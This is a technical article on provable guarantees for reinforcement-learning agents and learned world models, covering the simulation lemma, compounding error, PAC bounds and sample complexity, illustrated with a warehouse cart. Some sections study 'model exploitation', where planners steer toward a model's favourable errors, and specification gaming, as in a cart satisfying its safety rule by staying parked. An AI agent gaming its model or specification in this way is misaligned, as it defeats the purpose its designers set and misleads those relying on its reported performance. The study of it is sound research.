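# Provable guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents and their learned world models

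## What does it mean to prove something about a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have used it to train programs that beat people at games, steer robots or manage energy systems. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) writes that it has also become central to the later stages of training large language models. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what their actions will do, so that they can test plans without carrying them out.

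People usually evaluate reinforcement-learning agents by testing them, but tests cover only the situations that came up. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) argues that testing alone cannot rule out failures, because neural networks that choose actions can fail under rare conditions. A proof covers situations that nobody tested, provided that its assumptions hold. Its value depends on those assumptions and on whether it applies to the agent's real environment or only to a model of it.

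### A cart in a warehouse

Suppose a driverless cart carries parcels between shelves. At each step it senses its state (where it is, which way it faces, where the workers are) and takes an action (drive forward, turn left, turn right or wait). The next state is partly random because wheels slip and people step out from behind shelves. The cart also receives a reward between 0 and 1 for progress with its deliveries. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. This assumption fails if the state leaves out how fast each worker is walking, because the workers' earlier positions would then help to predict where they will be next.

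The cart's policy is the rule, here a neural network, by which it picks an action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards along a run, with a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This sum is the return, and the value of a state is the expected return from it. If γ is 0.99, a cart that earned the full reward at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so returns lie between 0 and 100. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets the discount factor γ as meaning that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance, here 1%, of ending at the next step. Under that interpretation, the cart would run for about 100 steps on average. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, treats 1/(1 − γ) as the effective planning horizon.

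But a shift lasts 1,000 steps, ten times that horizon. Suppose the cart earns full reward for 500 steps, then runs into a worker and earns nothing more. The accident lowers its return by 0.99⁵⁰⁰ × 100, or about 0.66 points out of 100. A theorem about returns can therefore constrain collisions only very weakly. Proving something about collisions requires a specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour, such as "during a shift the cart never enters a cell that a worker occupies".

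The cart's world model takes the present state and action and predicts the next state and the reward. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) builds one from two learned functions, one for each output, and uses "ground truth" to mean the real dynamics and rewards that these functions approximate. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, warns that researchers use "world model" inconsistently, with some also applying it to predictive regularities inside a network that has no separate dynamics function. The proofs discussed here mostly need a model with a separate dynamics function, because a verifier has to follow the predictions from one step to the next.

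The simplest way to learn such a model is to count. If the cart has driven forward on a wet patch 50 times and slipped 4 times, the model's slip probability is 8%. Counting fails when the state is a camera image, because the same image almost never appears twice. For that case, Oh describes a design with four parts. An encoder compresses each observation into a short latent state, a recurrent memory carries information from earlier steps, a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from that memory, and a decoder turns latent states back into observations. To imagine a run, the program encodes one real observation and then alternates between the policy and the dynamics network, with no further input from the sensors.

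Engineers can also write the model themselves. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a hybrid program, which combines discrete control decisions with differential equations. For the cart, the program would contain a choice between braking and accelerating, followed by the equations that determine speed and position from acceleration. Such a model is easier to read than a trained network, but engineers need to know the physics to write it.

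Murphy notes that dynamic programming can compute the best policy for a small MDP from its true transition probabilities and rewards, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities and rewards.

### Safe in the model, safe on the floor

A warehouse manager who hears "we have a safety proof for the cart" could take it to mean any of these:

- The world model is accurate: its predictions match what happens on the floor.
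- The policy meets the specification inside the world model.
- The policy meets the specification on the floor.

Verification tools can prove that a property holds inside the model. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a tool that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The tool returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no, meaning a run that breaks the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the yes as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. Including E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. E is a description of the warehouse, and Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use separate symbols for the model and the actual environment. If the two differ, or come to differ later, the verified properties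 may not hold in reality.

Neither an accurate model nor safe behavior in the model is enough alone. If the cart runs people over in an accurate model, it will also do so in reality. Delgrange gives an example of the opposite failure, where the agent is safe in the model but the model is wrong. A delivery agent has learned its way around the main corridor of a warehouse and finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and none appear in the agent's data.

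*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a more serious case. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Smith argues that there is no reason to think a correctness proof would have exposed the problem, because the program had not failed by the standards of its model, which did not include the moon.

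A proof of safety in the model and a bound on the model's error are together enough to bound the risk on the real floor. Suppose the verifier shows that in the model the cart hits someone on at most 1% of shifts. Suppose also that, for whole shifts under this policy, the total variation distance between the model and the floor is at most 3%, meaning that the probability of any event differs between them by at most 3 percentage points. Then the probability of a collision during a shift on the floor is at most 1% + 3% = 4%. The argument needs both bounds, and the error bound must hold for the policy being verified, because a model can be accurate on the main corridor and useless on the shortcut, and a new policy may use the shortcut more.

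Formal methods often use a different sense of accuracy. The model must allow everything that the real environment can do, but it may get every probability wrong. Seshia and colleagues call such a model over-approximate. Every real run is also a run of the model, so if no run of the model contains a collision, no real run does either. The drawback is false alarms. If the model lets a worker appear in any cell at any moment, every policy can lead to a collision in the model, and the verifier returns counterexamples that could never happen in the real environment.

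A cart with a bad model may be safe by luck, but a proof that relies on the model needs both premises. One can also skip the model, run the cart on the floor and count collisions. This replaces the premise that the model is accurate with the premise that later shifts resemble the sampled ones.

Measurements on the floor can provide evidence that the model is accurate, even while the cart is driving. Simulation cannot, because, as Smith points out, a simulation is itself an instance of the model. A million simulated shifts without an accident support only the claim that the cart is safe in the model. ModelPlex, a method that *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes in a case study on self-driving cars, combines a safety proof made in advance with a check on each pair of successive real states. If the model permits the step between them, the proof covers the new state. Otherwise, the proof no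 longer covers the cart, and the engineers find out only after the step has happened. Henzinger and colleagues have a statistical version for models that predict probabilities. Their monitor scores each prediction against the state that follows and keeps a running interval for the model's average score so far, with a bound on the chance that the interval is ever wrong. They are explicit that, without assumptions about the environment, these scores show little about how well the model fits overall.

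The philosopher James Fetzer drew a much more sweeping conclusion from this gap. He argued that because a program sits in the memory of a physical computer, proving properties of the abstract program cannot guarantee them for the real machine. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has had dramatic effects in the real world. That seems a fair answer to a blanket dismissal. But physicists trust the equation because measurements support it, and the cart's model needs the same kind of support.

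The specification may also differ from what people wanted. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, exactly as specified. The programmer rules out 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. The cart can obey "never enter a cell that a worker occupies" just as trivially by staying parked in its bay all day, provided nobody walks into the bay.

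### What each kind of guarantee licenses

A sound guarantee holds in every case that its assumptions allow, with no sampling error. Marzari and colleagues give a typical example for a navigating robot, which we can adapt to the cart: "With an obstacle directly ahead, and sensor noise within these limits, the cart never chooses to drive forward." This covers infinitely many sensor readings. It doesn't guarantee that the cart will get through a shift without a collision, because it applies to only one decision at a time, and a policy that withstands noise at every step can still get into trouble over many steps.

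Probabilistic guarantees limit how often something happens, for example "A shift contains a collision with probability at most 1%." This guarantee doesn't rule out a collision tomorrow, and if a company runs 100 carts for one shift a day, the guarantee allows an average of one shift with a collision per day. The unit of time also matters. A collision probability of 0.1% per step gives a 63% chance of at least one collision over 1,000 independent steps, so it can be a weaker guarantee than 1% per shift.

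The PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is the easiest kind to misread. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible after a stated number of episodes. If ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the cart's engineers can claim that "with 95% probability over the training data, our method yields a policy within 1 point of the optimal return." This doesn't mean that the cart is safe on 95% of shifts, because the 5% is the chance of having drawn misleading data, in which case the guarantee doesn't limit how bad the policy can be. Even a policy within 1 point of optimal can be unsafe, since crashing halfway through every shift lowers the return by only 0.66.

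Another common form of PAC bound limits the number of episodes during learning that fall short of optimal performance by more than ε. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that it doesn't otherwise restrict the learner, so those episodes can be arbitrarily bad. Their remedy, uniform-PAC, requires the bound to hold for all values of ε at once, which ensures long-run convergence. An algorithm with this guarantee could still play a significantly bad policy at some very late but finite time, according to *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

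Convergence in the limit is older and weaker. Q-learning, one of the earliest reinforcement-learning algorithms, keeps a table q with an estimated return for each pair of state s and action a. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves one entry by a step size α towards what the cart has just experienced:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)]

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy for gathering data, and step sizes that shrink as 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. It also assumes that the sequence of state-action pairs is aperiodic, meaning that returns to a pair follow no fixed cycle, and irreducible, meaning that every pair can eventually lead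 to every other. A crash that destroys the cart violates irreducibility. So does permanently abandoning an action, so the cart must keep steering toward shelves occasionally, however long it has been learning.

Under those conditions, the cart's table would approach the correct values if the cart kept learning forever. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't let us conclude that the table will be within 10 points of those values after a year. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed convergence paper whose own erratum indicates that a major result was entirely wrong. A proof checker catches mistakes of that sort in the derivation, but it can't check whether the warehouse meets the theorem's assumptions.

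### What "scale" measures

When researchers report that a guarantee scales, they may be referring to any of five quantities, and progress on one often leaves the others unchanged.

The number of states grows fastest. With 2,000 floor cells and 4 headings, the cart has 8,000 states. Including one worker's position raises this to 16 million, and including three workers' positions raises it to 64 trillion. The number of parameters in the policy network is a separate measure, since a large network can steer a cart with a simple state. Larger networks are harder to verify, though. Marzari and colleagues report that the worst-case computation for exact methods grows exponentially with network size.

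They find a similar difficulty with the number of steps. Methods that follow the policy and its environment together have to over-approximate the reachable states, and the approximation gets looser as the horizon grows, so a property that can be proved for 10 steps may not be provable for a shift of 1,000. Guarantees based on samples also need enough data. For small MDPs, Steier gives a data requirement proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, so adding one worker to the cart's state would multiply the data needed by 2,000.

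The remaining quantity, openness, is the extent to which things can happen that the state has no variable for. It has no unit. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which seeks such proofs for general-purpose systems, would have to handle a great deal of openness. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list all the relevant variables for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Smith expects models to do best in domains where people have already fixed the relevant objects and relationships, such as a warehouse inventory. A warehouse floor that the cart shares with cleaners, visitors and forklifts is much more open. More training data mostly improves predictions about variables already in the state, so it does little to address openness.

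## How does a small error in a world model grow into a large error in its predictions?

The 4% limit on the cart's collision risk relied on a model whose predictions for whole shifts were within 3 percentage points of the truth. But engineers usually train and test a world model one step at a time, comparing each predicted next state with the actual one. In an imagined run, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so if the model puts the cart 10 centimetres too far left at step 5, it predicts step 6 from the wrong place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the compounding-error problem.

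Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. This standard result uses bounds on a world model's one-step errors to bound the gap between a policy's predicted value and its true value.

### The simulation lemma

Let ε_R be the largest error in the model's predicted reward, and let ε_P be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, both over all states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the true value from state s and V̂(s) the value the model predicts.

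Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual proof. It starts from the fact that a value is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtract one line from the other, then add and subtract γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), which weights the true values by the model's probabilities. The gap splits into three pieces:

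- The rewards differ by at most ε_R.
- With the true values held fixed, the probabilities differ. Values lie between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), so moving a share ε_P of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the average by at most ε_P·R_max/(1−γ). Discounting multiplies this by γ.
- With the model's probabilities held fixed, the values differ. If Δ is the largest gap in any state, this piece is at most γΔ.

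So Δ ≤ ε_R + γ·ε_P·R_max/(1−γ) + γΔ. Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ·ε_P·R_max/(1−γ)²

The horizon 1/(1−γ) appears once for rewards and twice for transitions. A wrong reward costs something only at the step where it occurs, but a wrong transition can spoil everything after it. (Some papers, among them *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), measure transition error by adding up the absolute differences in probability. That sum is twice the total variation distance, which is why their formula has an extra 2 in the denominator.)

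For the cart, γ is 0.99 and R_max is 1. A 1% reward error contributes at most 1 point to the gap, while a 1% transition error contributes up to 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99 points, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that gets 99% of the probability right at every step therefore comes with almost no guarantee about the return. Lowering the limit to 1 point requires an ε_P of about 0.0001.

Part of the blame lies with the proof. It allows the model to misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, so after 200 steps it has counted 200%, which is more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two predictions still share. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−ε_P)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero but never goes below it. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

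|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P))

With perfect reward predictions, the two limits for the cart compare as follows:

| Transition error per step (ε_P) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

The improvement is large only for poor models. Predicting the return to within 1 point still requires a model error of about one in 10,000.

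No proof can give a tighter limit without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their limit exactly. In a version for the cart, the model predicts full reward forever, while in reality each step carries a 1% chance of a permanent breakdown. The model predicts a return of 100, but the true value is about 50.3. The error can be larger without discounting, where their limit for a 1,000-step shift at 1% error per step is about 900 points out of 1,000.

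These figures are for one policy, evaluated in both worlds. If the cart adopts whichever policy scores best in the model, it can lose up to twice the limit compared with the policy that is really best, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. At 1% error, this loss can reach 99.5 points out of 100.

### The probability of an accident

A collision barely changes the return, so a safety argument needs a version of the lemma for accident probabilities. Suppose we run the model and the real floor side by side from the same state, under the same policy, and pair their random outcomes so that they agree as often as possible. At each step, the two runs diverge with probability at most ε_P, so the probability that they diverge within H steps is at most H·ε_P. If they don't diverge, either both runs contain a collision or neither does, so the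 predicted and true accident probabilities differ by at most H·ε_P. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a similar argument for returns, based on the distance between the two distributions of whole runs.

Over a 1,000-step shift, the 3-point accuracy assumed for the cart thus requires a per-step error of 0.003%, and a 1% per-step error gives a limit of 1,000%, which is vacuous. Certifying the accident probability to within one in a million requires a per-step error of one in a billion. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument replaces H·ε_P with 1 − (1−ε_P)^H, but the two are practically equal at such small errors. The requirement can't be loosened much, because if the floor has a one-in-a-billion hazard at every step that the model lacks, the true risk over a shift exceeds the predicted risk by almost exactly one in a million.

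One can also measure collisions with a separate cost function, so that delivery rewards don't obscure them. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) extends Kearns and Singh's lemma to such costs. The model still has to be accurate enough to predict collisions.

### When errors fade

Lobel and Parr's worst case depends on a breakdown that lasts forever. A cart that takes a wrong turn but rejoins its route a few steps later loses very little, and a model that mispredicts the turn soon becomes accurate again. The mixing time τ of a Markov chain measures how long the influence of its starting state lasts. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) uses a bound in which this influence halves every τ steps. The effects of old errors therefore fade as new errors arrive, and the total drift is at most 2τ·ε_P, however long the run. With τ = 10 and a 1% error,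 the model's probabilities for where the cart is are never more than 20 percentage points off, and the limit on the return gap falls from 49.7 to 20. Errors in accident probabilities do not fade in this way, because a collision still counts even if the cart drives on normally afterwards.

Total variation distance is also a harsh measure for physical quantities. If the cart stops at exactly 5.000 metres and the model predicts exactly 5.001, the two predictions share no probability at all, and the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Measuring the error in metres makes more sense. Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and the dynamics multiply the distance between two states by at most L per step (L is called the Lipschitz constant). After H steps, the error is at most

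ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the prediction error after H steps that grows roughly like εL^H/(L−1) when L is above 1. Here ε is the error added at each step, and L is the most that one step can multiply an existing error. With a one-step error of 1 millimetre and 100 steps, the bound is 2.6 metres if L is 1.05 and 10 centimetres if L is 1. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 centimetre.

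Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, use the same idea to derive a limit on the gap in returns for deterministic dynamics. They also include the policy's sensitivity L_π, which measures how sharply its action changes with the state, because a slightly wrong state can trigger a different action. Their result requires γ·L·(1+L_π) < 1, so at the cart's discount factor L·(1+L_π) must stay below about 1.01. They leave open what happens above that. Across 525 simulated configurations, the limit overestimated the actual gap by a median of about 29-fold on one benchmark and 286-fold on the other, but on both the worst configuration came within about 0.1% of the limit. Most systems do far better than their bound, but we can't rely on that when proving a guarantee for a particular system.

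*SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on simple physical tasks. The errors of MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before, started low and then grew exponentially with the length of the prediction. The other three models' errors changed less. On a task with a spinning object, the errors fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

An agent can also correct its errors by observing its surroundings again. The controller in *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed little, which the paper tentatively attributes to the short horizon and the replanning. Planning this way helps the agent act well, but a claim about a whole shift must still cover 1,000 steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies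 for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

If only one policy matters, the model needn't be accurate everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, but doubles the constant. Suppose the cart's model is perfect in the main corridor and 50% wrong on the shortcut, and the policy spends one step in 10,000 on the shortcut. The worst-case lemma gives a useless limit of 4,950 points, while the one-policy version gives 0.99. The 0.99 limit no longer applies if the cart switches to a policy that always takes the shortcut.

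### Planners find the favourable errors

Planning causes that kind of switch. The usual training loss averages the model's error over the data, most of which come from places the agent already goes. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

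Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) give an example with four regions in *Deep SPI*. The agent starts in region 1. Action a₁ eventually takes it to region 2, and from there action a₃ takes it to region 4, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step. Action a₂ takes it from region 1 to region 3, where every reward is negative. The policy that gathers the training data almost never picks a₂, so region 3 barely appears in the data, and the learned model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to part of it. This mistake hardly changes the training loss. If the true reward there were −1 and one sample in 10,000 came from that part, the error of 21 would add only 0.0021 to the average reward error. But the best policy in the model now always picks a₂, which takes the agent into region 3 in the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues respond by keeping each new policy close to the one that gathered the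 data.

A planner can overrate its chosen plan even when the model's errors are neither large nor systematic. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are equally good in reality, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, its choice will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average.

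Researchers call this failure model exploitation. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) illustrate it in *RENEW* with a maze in which an imagined route passes through a wall and reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. Their maze models, trained on a small set of recorded moves, predicted 84% to 88% of transitions correctly, but a single missing wall is enough to create a false shortcut.

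Better training can shrink the problem, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it essentially never disappears. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. With finitely many states and actions, and all stationary policies available, every inaccurate model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or either the model or reality makes all policies equally good. The proof treats policies as points in a continuous space, since action probabilities can vary continuously. At each point, it compares the direction that raises the predicted return fastest with the direction that raises the true return fastest. Unless these directions always coincide, some small change in the policy raises the predicted return and lowers the true one. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

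The theorem says nothing about the size of the reversal, and a reversal worth a thousandth of a point wouldn't trouble a warehouse manager. The same paper therefore asks how far ahead an agent can plan if its designer tolerates reversals of up to d points. For rewards between 0 and 1, the longest safe horizon is

[(1 + d) + √((1 − d)² + 4d/ε_P)] / 2

With a 1% error and a tolerance of 1 point, this comes to 11 steps. Over the cart's horizon of 100 steps, the result rules out only reversals of more than 49.7 points, the same figure as Lobel and Parr's. The formula gives the exact worst case, so a particular model may do much better.

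Experiments suggest that this danger also arises in practice. Dann and colleagues trained simulators on a million steps of experience from each of four control tasks, then trained new policies only in those simulators. Policies trained in a standard simulator failed on three of the four tasks in the original environment, which was itself a physics program. Simulators trained on data gathered by an adversary, a policy rewarded for finding the model's mistakes, produced near-optimal policies on all four. A separate accuracy test, with training data that deliberately under-represented the difficult regions, shows why average error misleads. On a pendulum, the standard model had an error of 0.055 on average and 0.178 in the sensitive regions. The adversarially trained model had a higher average error, 0.076, but an error of only 0.081 in the sensitive regions.

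Robot models that predict video have similar trouble over long runs. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *WoVR*. A standard measure of visual error rose in all four when the predicted video grew from 128 to 512 frames, for example from 0.069 to 0.105 in OpenSora. An earlier method that trains robot policies inside OpenSora raised the success rate on one set of tasks from 36.4% to 65.4%, but left it at 13.8% on a set of long tasks. Jiang and colleagues reached 35.8% on the long tasks by using a more stable model, updating it as the policy changed, and starting some imagined runs close to the decisive moments, so that the model had fewer steps in which to make errors.

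Such models can overestimate how well a policy performs even before anyone optimises against them. *DreamTrue* (2026) used world models to predict the outcomes of 240 action sequences on simulated two-armed robot tasks, and compared the predicted success rates with the simulator's. The baseline model often predicted success for grasps that failed. A line fitted to its predictions implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.92 percentage points, compared with 7.08 for the paper's own model.

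## How much data would a proof of accuracy need?

The simulation lemma guarantees a prediction of the cart's return to within 1 point only if the transition probabilities are accurate to about 0.0001. The error in a probability estimated by counting shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so reaching this accuracy takes around 100 million trials of every action in every state, even if each action has only two possible outcomes. An agent that only has to find a good policy needs less data, and theorists now know fairly precisely how much it needs.

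### When the agent can list every state

The standard result gives the learner a generative model, which here means a simulator that the learner can set to any state and action, and that returns a random next state. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analysed a simple method that draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, counts the outcomes and plans in the resulting model. With S states and A actions, it estimates the optimal value of every action to within ε from a total of about

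S·A / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, multiplied by a logarithm. Each factor has its own cause:

- **S·A** appears because nothing links the pairs. What happens when the cart brakes in one aisle reveals nothing about braking in the next.
- **1/ε²** comes from averaging, since halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples.
- **1/(1−γ)³** comes from errors that build up over the horizon.
- **The logarithm**, of S·A/δ, is the price of getting all the estimates right at once with probability 1 − δ.

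Values for the cart run up to 100, so a crude argument lets n samples misjudge the average value of the next state by about 100/√n. Over a horizon of 100 steps, these errors add up to 10,000/√n, and getting that down to 1 point takes 100 million samples per pair, or 1/(1−γ)⁴. Azar and colleagues reduced the power from 4 to 3 by showing that chance can't have its largest possible effect at every step. The variance of the return is a discounted sum of the variances from individual steps. Because returns lie between 0 and 100, this sum is at most 100² = 10,000, or about 100 for each of 100 steps. A typical step then has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 100, the accumulated error is about 1,000/√n, and a million samples per pair, or 1/(1−γ)³, are enough.

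A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value can still lose more than ε, because it may choose slightly wrong actions many times in a row. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved the same data requirement for the policy itself, at every useful level of accuracy. They also proved that no method that fixes the number of samples per pair in advance can do better by more than a constant factor. They say an earlier lower bound by Azar and colleagues had gaps in its proof.

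The formula gives these amounts for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Problem | States | Actions | Samples | Time at a million samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart alone | 8,000 | 4 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 9 hours |
| Cart and one worker | 16 million | 4 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 2 years |
| Machine with ten sensors, each with ten levels | 10 billion | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1,600 years |
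| Cart and three workers | 64 trillion | 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 million years |

The constants matter a great deal. For the machine with ten sensors, if a 5% chance of failure is allowed, Zurek and Chen's theorems imply that 66 million years of sampling is enough and that anything under seven months is too little. Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million raises their data requirement by only about a third.

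A guarantee of this kind doesn't show that the world model is accurate. The model contains S²·A transition probabilities, but the data requirement grows only with S·A, so the policy can be nearly optimal while most of those probabilities are still poorly estimated. The errors average out when the model is used to estimate the return that the agent is maximising, but they may not when it is used to estimate the probability of a collision.

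### When the agent has to explore

Nobody can set a real warehouse and its workers to an arbitrary state, so a cart that learns on the floor has to drive to a place before it can try anything there. In the worst case, this requires little extra data. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) considered an agent that learns over repeated episodes of H steps. They proved that about S·A·H³/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and they cite earlier work showing that even a learner with a generative model needs data of the same order. This amounts to S·A·H⁴/ε² transitions. The additional factor of H arises because their transition probabilities may change from one step of the episode to the next, so the agent has H separate models to learn.

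Their algorithm is deliberately optimistic. It builds a model by counting, adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, and follows the policy that is best in the resulting model. If the policy does as well as predicted, the agent has lost nothing. If it does worse, the agent has collected data where the model was too optimistic. In the example of Delgrange and colleagues, the agent would walk into region 3, collect the negative rewards there and correct its model.

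Researchers measure the loss from such excursions by regret, the total return the agent loses over all its episodes compared with the best policy. In this case regret grows like √(S·A·H³·K) over K episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier algorithms reached this rate only after many episodes. One from 2017 needed S³·A·H³ of them, or 5 × 10³⁶ for the machine with ten sensors and H = 100. Zhang and colleagues' rate holds from the first episode, apart from a logarithm raised to the fifth power, which for this machine exceeds a billion. Their bound improves if the environment is nearly deterministic, but they prove that a term of S·A·H² is unavoidable.

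### Replacing the count of states

The number of states usually grows much faster than the horizon. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) gives the example of tic-tac-toe on a 5-by-5 board, where a game lasts at most 25 moves but the board has 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) patterns. Guarantees for larger problems therefore need some structure that lets experience in one state count as evidence about another.

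Linear MDPs have the simplest structure of this kind. The designer supplies d numbers, called features, for each state-action pair. Rewards and transition probabilities must both be weighted sums of these features φ(s, a):

R(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ and P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′)

The agent knows φ but not θ or μ. Substituting both into the equation for the value of an action under a policy π gives

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)·[θ + γ Σ μ(s′) V(s′)]

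The bracket doesn't depend on s or a, so it is a list of d weights, which the agent can learn instead of one value per pair. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) fits the weights by least squares and adds a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of features. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) reaches the best possible regret for this class, up to logarithmic factors. But the class is narrow. If the cart moves reliably from each of 2,000 cells to a different neighbouring cell, no set of fewer than 2,000 features can make its transitions linear.

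The Bellman rank covers more cases. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) starts from a set of candidate value functions. A correct candidate is consistent, meaning that the value it gives to the present equals the reward plus the value it gives to what follows. The Bellman rank is the rank of a table with a row for each policy that could bring the agent to a given step, a column for each candidate, and the candidate's average inconsistency in each cell. If the rank is 20, then 20 well-chosen policies expose every inconsistency that any of the policies could expose. When a robot's camera images all arise from 20 hidden states, its learning problem can have a rank this low, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how many different images it sees.

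Another measure, the eluder dimension, is roughly the number of times an agent can meet a situation whose value it can't determine from its earlier observations. It is small for linear functions, since d independent observations determine d weights. It can be much larger for neural networks. A network may contain a unit that responds only to a tiny region of its inputs, so the agent can't learn about that region from data elsewhere, and the number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) combines this measure with the Bellman rank to define a class of problems that includes those where either measure is small.

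*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) aims at a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient. Its decision-estimation coefficient takes the agent's current estimate M̂ and a class of possible models M, and asks how well the agent can choose a probability distribution p over policies:

min over p, max over M, of the average of [loss of π in M − λ × D²(M, M̂)]

Here D² measures how differently M and M̂ predict what the agent will observe under policy π, and λ sets the weight of information relative to loss. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always choose policies that either perform well or reveal that its estimate is wrong. The resulting upper and lower bounds match, apart from a term for the difficulty of estimation. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) puts this term at no more than log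 |M| for a finite class of |M| models. For networks with a million parameters of 16 bits each, that is about 11 million. Network size is therefore a smaller obstacle than the chance that two networks match on all the data so far but differ on the next decision.

Learned world models usually rely on a simple latent state behind rich observations. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) shows that guarantees for most well-studied classes of latent dynamics don't carry over to an agent that sees only images. The agent needs an accurate decoder to explore the latent states, but it can learn one only after exploring them.

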